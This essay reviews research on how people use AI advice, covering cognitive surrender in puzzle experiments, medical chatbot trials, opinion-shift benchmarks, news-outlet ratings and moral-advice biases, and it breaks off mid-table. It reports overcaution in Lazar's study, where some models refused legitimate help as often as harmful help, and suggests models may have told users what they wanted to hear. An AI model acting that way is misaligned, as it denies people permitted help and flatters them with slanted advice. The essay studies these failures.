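In the laboratory experiment, people who opened the chat and received a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. These figures exclude cases where people didn't open the chat, a condition that press reports tend to omit. For example, Kyle Orland of Ars Technica wrote in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted "faulty AI reasoning" 73.2% of the time, without stating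 that condition. In the laboratory, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice, so they followed the advice on about 42% of those puzzles.

Even the 79.8% overstates the advice's effect, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one that the puzzle already suggests. People without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. If those who opened the chat would have done equally badly alone, the wrong advice caused about 26 extra errors in every 100 such cases. That is still a lot for puzzles that a person can check with one addition. But someone who had already settled on 10 cents and opened the chat to confirm it did not surrender a judgement to the assistant. Shaw and Nave count that person as surrendering, because they infer the lack of scrutiny from the final answer.

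People who trusted AI more were more likely to open the chat and to follow its advice when it was wrong. In the laboratory, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the assistant may also have shaped their trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often.

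A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, they solved 32.6% of the puzzles, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. The time limit made no reliable difference to how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). Among people who used the chat at least twice, those under time pressure solved 12.1% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong and 71.3% when it was right, which was more than people with unlimited time solved without AI.

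In the remaining experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because they received both money and feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped. The feedback would have shown them within a few puzzles that the assistant was unreliable, whereas the official may wait years to learn whether her memo was wrong. Participants in this experiment also reported about as much confidence after each puzzle when the assistant was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

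### When deference is rational

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Their own data make this point more strongly than they do. Let *a* be the share of puzzles that the assistant gets right, and let *R* and *W* be people's accuracy when it is right and when it is wrong. With access to the assistant, their overall accuracy is

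$$aR + (1-a)W$$

In the laboratory, with *a* at one half, this comes to about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people without AI. Participants did slightly better with an adviser that was wrong half the time than with no adviser at all. If *U* is accuracy without AI, access breaks even when

$$a = \frac{U - W}{R - W}$$

This gives 36% for the laboratory experiment. The same calculation for the incentive experiment shows how the answer depends on what people can do by themselves:

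| Group | Without AI | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Break-even accuracy of assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Online, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Online, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People with incentives and feedback solved more puzzles without help, so an assistant that was right half the time no longer helped them. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would have helped every group. If the laboratory participants had used such an assistant in the same way, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles. They would have solved 95% by copying every answer, so their biggest mistake would have been not opening the chat.

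All this assumes that people know how good the adviser is, which the participants did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person can quickly check each answer, that her check catches 70% of wrong answers but also rejects 10% of right ones, and that she then solves 60% of the rejected questions herself. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, she gets about 91 answers per hundred right by checking: 81 that she accepts and about 10 that she works out. She would get 90 right by copying everything. If the adviser is right only half the time, she gets 69 right by checking and 50 by copying. So if she cannot tell which adviser she has, checking takes more effort but gets her slightly more right answers with the good adviser and many more with the poor one.

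Whether deference is justified therefore depends, as epistemic authority does, on having good grounds to think the adviser reliable. Many participants probably had some grounds, since a well-known chatbot would normally do well on short puzzles, and "surrender" is a harsh word for relying on it. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". On this basis, the official can justify relying on the model for the traffic forecasts in her memo if it has a good record on forecasts, but not for the contested recommendation.

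### Medical questions and missing information

A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but a person asking about a headache has to decide which facts to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that having to choose changes the problem. They gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios each to treat as their own. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

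Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it named at least one condition on the list. They randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the web or went straight to a trusted site, such as the National Health Service website.

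When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies that even the control group succeeded less than half the time. The control group was no better or worse at choosing a course of action.

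On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches" or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing a course of action, which determines whether a patient goes to hospital or stays at home.

The transcripts show that both users and models left out relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users had not told them enough. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which a doctor would have asked about.

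Users were also bad at picking out the right suggestion when they got one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only a little better than choosing among the suggestions at random. Two users seem to have judged the model as they would a person. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

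The models also made errors. In one conversation, a model gave both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two users with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain part of the difference.

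The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much knowledge was lost. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may have named more, giving it more chances to match the doctors' list. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem because both groups were people answering the same questions.

Tests without human users did not predict how well people would do with the models' help. The models usually passed medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases where a model scored above 80%, its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. These named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios from real people.

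Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object to exam-style tests that stop a model from asking clarifying questions, so they tested five newer models with messages written as patients write them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the related criticism that in an ordinary test case, someone has already turned the patient's story into a clear clinical description. The paper calls the difference between the story and the description the "preformulation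 gap", so it examines whether a model asks the key questions first.

These studies measure what models write, not what lay people decide after reading it. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes the trial closest to ordinary use. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The approach is promising because a chatbot that takes a medical history asks for the details that users in the Oxford trial left out. But the trial took place at one hospital, with funding from Google's parent company, and had no comparison group. It cannot show whether people at home would now do better with a chatbot than with a search engine.

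### Policy questions and a borrowed standard

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use deliberative polls as a standard for judging a model's influence on policy opinions, because an opinion on something like a wealth tax can't be scored as right or wrong. In these polls, participants receive balanced briefings, discuss the issue in groups and question experts. People who disagree about which way a model should move opinion on a tax may still agree that this process is a fair way to move it. The researchers argue that if conversations with a model shift opinion as a deliberative poll did, that is some initial evidence that the model's influence is benign.

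The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, climate, voting and chatbot design from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Each of 4,088 Americans gave their views on the proposals within one topic before and after talking to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters were assigned to discuss the topic, which they did for ten minutes on average. The rest talked about travel, to show whether using a chatbot or answering the questions twice would alone change people's views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in views with the change in the original poll.

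Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after conversations with a model. The association was statistically significant for questions on US politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), but did not appear among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views.

The conversations did not, however, bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations, it was practically unchanged (0.03 points wider). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, but the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. It may also matter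 that users talk to a chatbot alone, whereas participants in a poll meet people who disagree with them.

According to the paper's abstract, the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects". That is too strong, and the discussion section includes the caveat that a match in direction does not mean the same process caused both changes. A leaflet with facts from only one side could also move average opinion in the same direction as a poll. No group in the experiment read a leaflet or talked to another person, so the results cannot show what the conversation added to the information in it.

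Averages also hide much of what happens when people deliberate. If one person moves from 3 to 7 on a proposal and another from 7 to 3, the average stays at 5. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found much reordering of this kind in real deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, which supplied more than half of the proposals in *DeliberationBench*. On 93% of the questions at that forum, people who deliberated changed order relative to one another more than a control group did. They were also more likely to change their opinions in response to well-justified arguments. A model could match the average shift without any of this happening.

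The questions about chatbots raise a further difficulty because the companies that build the models have an interest in the answers. One proposal in the supplement by Hewitt and colleagues would let chatbots use a person's online activity to personalise their replies. The travel conversations rule out an effect from simply using a chatbot, but they don't rule out a slant in what the chatbot wrote about the proposals.

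The comparison is more useful for spotting possible problems than for ruling them out, because both good and bad influence can produce a match with the poll. If a model moved people strongly against the direction of a poll, especially if the shift would benefit its developer, someone should read the conversations to find out why. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, the model might have given better information than the poll's briefing materials.

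Users' impressions would be a poor substitute for such monitoring. Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. Yet the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed people's views.

### Accepting too much and asking too little

People failed in different ways in the puzzle experiments and the medical trial, so the remedies differ. In the puzzles, people had all the information they needed but accepted wrong answers they could have checked. A more accurate assistant would reduce these mistakes, as would feedback that prompts people to check. In the medical trial, the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge would have helped little. Users needed a model that asked for missing symptoms and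 made clear which of its suggestions mattered most. A general warning to distrust AI might have made their results worse by leading them to ignore the right suggestion along with the wrong ones.

The official could make both mistakes with one memo. Suppose she knows that the city will cut its early buses next spring but does not think to tell the model. The model then recommends a congestion charge, assuming that most drivers can switch to the bus, and she accepts the recommendation because the argument reads well. The memo would have been just as fluent if she had mentioned the cut, but it might have recommended something else.

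## Similar verdicts on different grounds: news ratings and moral advice

Two judges can reach the same verdict on different grounds, and they will then disagree in cases where those grounds support different verdicts. Suppose an experienced transport planner reads the official's memo and says he would have recommended the same charge with the same exemptions. The official will probably take this as a sign that the model weighed the matter much as the planner would, though the model may have reached its recommendation on different grounds. Researchers have compared verdicts and grounds in news outlet reliability and moral advice, two areas where people already ask models for judgements.

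### Rating news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared six models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on criteria such as editorial standards, corrections and openness about ownership. Each model received the text of 2,286 English-language homepages, one at a time, and labelled each outlet reliable or unreliable. The prompt did not define "reliable". The models also had to give the outlet's political leaning and keywords explaining the label.

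When NewsGuard rated an outlet unreliable, the models agreed in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. They did less well on outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable. GPT-4o mini classified 32% of these as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Results were similar when the models were compared with a second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about three quarters of outlets with middling credibility as unreliable.

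The researchers then gave the models only the web addresses, without the homepages. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect rater. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. Much of the agreement with NewsGuard may therefore come from what the models learned in training about each outlet's reputation. People also rely on reputation, often sensibly, but it can be out of date. If a local news site changed hands last month, an official who asks a model about it may get a verdict on the old site with keywords that appear to describe the new one.

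To compare grounds as well as verdicts, Loru and colleagues gave one model and 50 people the same procedure. The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the direct comparison with people does not cover the other models. The people were Italian speakers with no training in checking sources. The procedure had four steps:

1. Choose five of six criteria for judging a news site and rank them by importance, before looking at any site.
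2. Open the site's homepage and read up to two articles.
3. Score the site from 1 to 5 on each chosen criterion.
4. Decide whether the site is reliable.

For Gemini, separate AI agents handled each part of the work. One chose the criteria, two fetched the pages, five each scored one criterion and wrote an explanation, and the last turned their assessments into a verdict. Each human participant did all the work alone for six sites.

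On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups could assess, Gemini rejected every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but it also rejected many reliable ones. The participants trusted outlets about equally often whether NewsGuard considered them reliable or not. Gemini rejected 77% of the outlets that participants trusted, but this disagreement is not evidence that Gemini was wrong, because the participants' trust did not track reliability. Gemini's perfect record on unreliable outlets is not strong evidence in its favour either, because a rater that rejects most outlets will reject most of the unreliable ones.

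### The criteria people and models chose

The six criteria were factual accuracy, author accountability, ownership transparency, diversity of perspectives, manipulative language and professional writing. Nearly every participant and Gemini ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently placed ownership transparency in its top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave more weight than Gemini did to manipulative language and professional writing.

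In this experiment, the people judged by the prose, while Gemini emphasized ownership, which is closer to what professional fact-checkers look into.

Loru and colleagues think people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about content, while the model, which made the same first choice, was following associations between words. The experiment did not measure this difference. Participants gave scores and a yes or no, with no written reasons, and the 15 to 20 minute session left little more than three minutes per site. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a 2026 article for Scientific American, Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the paper's authors, goes further and says the people considered external facts, earlier events and their own experience. They may have done so, but it did not bring their verdicts any closer to NewsGuard's.

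The criteria are also weak evidence of how Gemini reached its verdicts. Gemini ranked them before it had seen any page, when asked what matters in general. Like a reasoning trace, the ranking can differ from whatever determined the verdicts.

### Epistemia and the seven differences

Loru and colleagues introduced the term "epistemia" for plausible language taking the place of evaluation. Two months later, Quattrociocchi and colleagues developed it into a claim about how people and models work. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a situation to reaching a verdict that reflects one's values, and find a "fault line" between people and models at each stage.

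| Fault line | People | Models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and contact with others | Start from text |
| Parsing | See a scene with people, objects and intentions | Split a string into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that direct attention | Have no aims of their own |
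| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Follow correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgement | Cannot monitor their own uncertainty and must produce an answer |
| Value | Express commitments and bear the consequences | Predict text with nothing at stake |

Some of these contrasts are more convincing than others. The parsing contrast compares the first step of a model's processing with the end result of human perception. A retina does not detect intentions either, so the comparison should include later processing. The metacognition contrast is too absolute. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that models' internal probabilities carry some information about which answers to doubt, even if the models' prose conveys it badly. The claim about causes relies largely on tests that particular models failed, and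 newer models may pass them.

The differences in motivation and value are easier to defend. A planner who recommends a congestion charge may have to face the shopkeepers it affects, and will remember if the last scheme failed. A model that writes the same recommendation has no career or neighbours to lose. It therefore lacks one of the pressures that keep human advisers careful, though this does not make its advice wrong.

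Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate, because the harm lies in people accepting a finished answer without evaluating it. Under this definition, no record of accuracy could show that epistemia is absent. The definition would also cover a patient who follows a good doctor's advice without understanding it, even if the patient has good reason to trust the doctor. The term describes a real danger when people have no good reason to trust the source.

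### When different grounds make a judgement worse

A different criterion is not necessarily worse. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* proposes deciding whether to keep a bias by how well it works in practice, and criteria can be judged the same way. For the Italian outlets, Gemini's criteria identified bad sources at least as well as the participants' criteria did.

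The test is more revealing when a cue is misleading. Political vocabulary often accompanies misinformation, so a rater that treated it as a warning sign could do well on most sites but would misjudge a careful conservative newspaper. The six models made errors of this kind. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, they classified right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. When they listed the homepage words that had determined their ratings, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" appeared often for unreliable outlets. Loru and colleagues attribute the pattern to correlations in the training data and do not think it shows that the models have partisan preferences.

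This is the paper's best evidence that the grounds for a verdict matter. High overall agreement with experts concealed a mistake that falls on one side of politics, and a user who checked ten well-known sites would probably never notice it. The finding depends on accepting NewsGuard's ratings as the standard, which can be partly tested by counting false stories and missing corrections. No similar count is available for testing a standard of moral advice.

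### Advice that people prefer to an ethicist's

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The Decoder reported that, in an earlier part of the work, people had also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans, though by small margins. According to Scientific American, a preprint of the paper concluded that models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

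The published title makes a narrower claim, of "perceived" expertise. The raters saw only finished texts, so the writing itself may have swayed them. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had already found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students when they did not know the sources. In response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argued that the style of the model's answers explains the preference. Beliefs about the source also matter. In *A moral Turing test*, which used two older models, people agreed more with a justification when they thought a human had written it, whether or not one had.

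The ratings are still some evidence of quality, since advice that 900 readers find thoughtful is unlikely to be foolish. Contested questions also have no agreed answers that would allow a better measure. But an adviser can please readers on every dilemma and still be responding to the wrong features of each one. To test for this, an experimenter has to change the dilemma and see what happens to the answer.

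### Yes, no and inaction

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first compared the choices of a range of models on 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. Other dilemmas set a cost–benefit calculation against a moral rule. In these, people tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, which psychologists call omission bias, and the models showed this bias more strongly than the people did.

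A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their advice depended on how the question was worded. People did not show this tendency. A model with this tendency would advise the official against the charge if she asked, "Should the city introduce the charge?", but in favour of it if she asked, "Should the city keep the roads free of charge?"

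Asking every question both ways separates the two effects. If *A* is the share of answers favouring inaction when the question is whether to act, and *B* is that share when the question is whether to refrain, then

$$\text{pull towards ``no''} = \frac{A - B}{2}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model might favour inaction 80% of the time when asked whether to act and 50% when asked whether to refrain. The average, 65%, shows how much the model favours inaction once the effects of the wording cancel out, and each wording pulls its answers 15 points away from that average. An experimenter can compare the average with the figure for people.

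Of the two biases, the stronger preference for inaction is not clearly a defect. Many doctors and philosophers think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a model that leans further that way than the average American may differ without being wrong. But no moral theory holds that the right policy depends on whether someone asked about acting or refraining. If an adviser reverses its advice when the question is reversed, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if we don't know which.

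Cheung and colleagues found the same biases when they used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. If so, the biases might change considerably between generations of models.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found that an even smaller change, renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' responses. Their paper, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work on how closely models' moral judgements match people's, and they concluded that the earlier findings could not stand. This affects favourable results as much as unfavourable ones, since a model that appears to share human values under one set of labels may not appear to under another.

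### The facsimile problem

Results like these allow two explanations of a good moral answer. The model may have responded to what matters in the case, or it may have produced the kind of answer that usually follows such a question. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding. The researchers are from Google DeepMind and several universities. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that moral performance means producing appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

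Imitation is a serious possibility because models' training data include the standard dilemmas, the experiments that used them and decades of commentary. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam can get full marks on it, but those marks don't show how she would handle a new question.

Haas and colleagues therefore recommend two kinds of test. Adversarial tests are designed to make an imitation fail by using new cases whose familiar wording suggests the wrong answer. Confirmatory tests check for the pattern of answers that competence would produce.

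One example in the roadmap involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. In a case like this, an infertile man's father might donate sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. The man would then be both the child's father and, by descent, its half-brother. The child's biological parents are unrelated, so a warning about inbreeding is misplaced, but a model that reacts to the story's resemblance to incest will give one. Better questions are what the family will tell the child and whether the wife felt free to refuse.

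Suppose the donor is the wife's father instead of the husband's. Only one word of the story changes, from "his" to "her", but the child's biological parents are now father and daughter, which creates a real risk of inherited disease. A competent adviser would respond very differently to the two versions. A model that objects to both because they resemble incest, or accepts both because they resemble ordinary sperm donation, is responding to surface similarities.

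The roadmap also calls for testing models with changes that should not affect their verdicts. In May's example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers need both relevant and irrelevant changes, because a model that never alters its verdict would pass every test with irrelevant details, and a model that alters it at random would appear responsive to relevant ones.

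If a model passed many such tests on new cases, "facsimile" would be a much weaker criticism. Its answers would depend on the right features of a situation, which is most of what a person wants from an adviser's judgement, regardless of how the model works inside. It still could not take responsibility for the advice. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he expects that future ones might.

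### Tests that go beyond the verdict

Until recently, few researchers ran tests of this kind. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 asked for a justification. Three examined whether a model could tell when it needed more information, the ability that would have helped most in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Only one required models to pick out what mattered from raw information. In the rest, whoever wrote the scenario had already selected the relevant details.

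All three authors also worked on an experiment that tried to fill the gap. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models and a group of lay people to analyse short cases in five steps: identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give the reasons they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers, without being told who wrote them, and chose the better one for each step.

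The researchers expressed each model's standing as a number β, with the lay answers fixed at zero. It converts into the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the lay one:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

On 12 cases from published research, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any step. In identifying relevant features, judges preferred GPT-4o's answer to the lay answer about 58% of the time (β = 0.33) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 53% of the time (β = 0.14). The second experiment used 12 new cases, with the moral language removed and the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. Claude's figure fell to 41% (β = −0.35). Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also fell below the lay answers, to 45% and 47%, while the other three models did not differ significantly from them. Once the relevant features had been identified, all six models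 gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did.

The percentages are less dramatic than Kilov and colleagues' phrase "striking reversal" suggests. The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several lay answers to each case. The two experiments also used different cases, so something other than the added noise may explain the drop.

In the second experiment, the researchers also collected answers from professional moral philosophers. Unexpectedly, the judges did not prefer these to the lay answers on any step. Philosophers may be no better than lay people at analysing everyday cases, or lay judges may be unable to recognise better analysis. Either way, outscoring a philosopher such as Appiah with lay judges is a poor test of GPT-4o's expertise.

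The same group has since become much more optimistic. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 cases and gave models each one in a clean version and in versions with distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat. They compared the features the model listed for each version, using a measure of similarity in meaning, and found that the lists hardly changed. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Seth Lazar, who leads the group, writes that on this test the ability to spot what matters in a written case "basically seems solved". A very small model failed badly, so it is possible to fail the test. But the test measures stability, so a model that overlooks the same fact in both versions would score well.

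A second paper from the group, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), revisits MoReBench, a set of 1,000 cases for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. The best models had scored about 60% to 70%. When the group had models write such lists under the same instructions as the philosophers, the match with the philosophers' lists rose as high as 89%. Vague wording in the human lists caused some of the earlier low scores. The paper limits its conclusion to structured dilemmas and notes that a model may still do badly where it has to resist irrelevant framing.

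Two other results in Lazar's essay are less favourable. One experiment tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and compared this with cases where refusing would be right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both, so whether refusal was justified made little difference to their answers. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, also failed to distinguish the cases, but it erred by helping too readily. Claude and Gemini did better. Lazar blames the way companies train the models rather than an inability to tell the cases apart.

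The other experiment tested whether models' choices were coherent. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in increasing order of desirability, such as a rising number of lives saved. Models chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent judge should choose a version at least as often as the less desirable one below it. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet had chatbot training. Some of the lapses may be due to chance, since each pair was tested only 20 times. But the models ranked the seven versions correctly about 97% of the time when asked directly, so they often failed to apply an ordering they could state.

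Lazar considers coherence the most important remaining test, because current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a particular question. One good answer or memo is therefore weak evidence of what the model would write in the next case.

### People rationalise too

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that people fail many of these tests too. The shoppers who chose stockings by position gave other reasons for their choice. People show omission bias, and *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* notes that human moral judgment often rests on intuition and can reverse when an irrelevant detail of the description changes. If an after-the-fact justification showed that no reasoning had occurred, it would show this about many people as well.

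The reply defeats the common argument that a model must judge differently from a person if its stated reasons are not what caused its answer. Inconsistency alone does not show a difference either. Models and people have to be compared on the same test, and the evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Gemini was better than the lay participants at recognising unreliable news sites, but the models did worse than people on yes-or-no wording because people had no comparable bias towards answering "no".

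The link between stated principles and judgements was also weaker in older models than in people. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Lazar's group, describes a study that asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 which moral values they endorsed and then had them judge concrete cases. The stated values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in the models' judgements, compared with 17% to 38% in people's. Stated values therefore predict people's judgements only a little, and they predicted those two models' judgements hardly at all. The review also describes an analysis of 640 trolley problems, in which a runaway tram will kill some people unless someone diverts it towards others. The models' reasoning before an answer appealed more to duties, and their explanations afterwards appealed more to consequences. People may well do something similar, but the analysis did not test them.

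The reply also leaves out the institutions and other people that, Lazar observes, hold human incoherence in check. A planner who opposes a charge on Monday and supports it on Thursday, because someone phrased the question differently, will have a colleague who remembers his first answer. An official who uses a model will notice such a reversal only if she thinks to ask twice, and usually nobody else sees both answers. A planner's quirks also affect only the few councils he advises. If a widely used model leans towards "no", a campaigner who asks whether to introduce the charge may bring a council meeting a well-argued page against it, while another who asks whether to keep the roads free may bring the same meeting a well-argued page against keeping them free.

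## Groups of language models compared with citizens' assemblies

A single adviser's answer can depend on how the transport official words her question, so she might consult a group instead. She could tell five copies of a model that they are members of a citizens' assembly on the congestion charge, then read the transcript of their discussion. The discussion would take minutes instead of several weekends. The transcript would probably look like good deliberation, with reasons, courtesy and replies to other speakers. To test how closely such discussions resemble good deliberation, researchers have borrowed two measures from political science. One scores how participants talk, and the other compares their reasons with the policies they prefer.

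### Scoring how participants talk

Political scientists developed the best-known measure of discourse quality, the Discourse Quality Index, for parliamentary debates. Coders read each contribution and score whether the speaker justifies claims, shows respect, makes constructive proposals and engages with opposing positions. In work on "the deliberative deficit", Flechtner used AQuA, a program trained on similar scores from human coders. It rates a text from 0 to 4.

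These scores capture something important, since a discussion in which nobody gives reasons or answers anyone is hardly deliberation. But a high score does not show that anyone took in what the others said. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, object that the Discourse Quality Index mostly rates individuals and cannot detect whether participants weigh all the relevant considerations. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, demonstrated the problem by having AI agents argue without seeing one another's contributions. AI judges scored these monologues at least as high as real exchanges for justification, respect and concern for the common good.

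### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer and colleagues wanted to measure meta-consensus, the shared understanding of how considerations bear on policies. In a group that has it, any two members should agree about policies roughly as much as they agree about the considerations. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely a group fits this pattern.

Members answer a survey in private before and after they deliberate. They rate about 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a set of policies, usually fewer than ten. For example, a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, considered the future of a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. One statement was "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree", and another was that tourism is the track's most important use. The policies ranged from sealing the road to closing it and restoring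 the land.

For every pair of members, the researchers calculate two Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two people place the same items. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no overall relationship. One correlation covers the considerations and the other covers the policy preferences. Flechtner gives the formula as

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \lvert \rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j) \rvert$$

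where *C* stands for a member's ratings of the considerations, *P* for the same member's policy ranking, ρ for the Spearman correlation and *n*ₚ for the number of pairs. In other words, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

Suppose three councillors complete such a survey on the congestion charge, with these invented results:

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
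|---|---|---|---|
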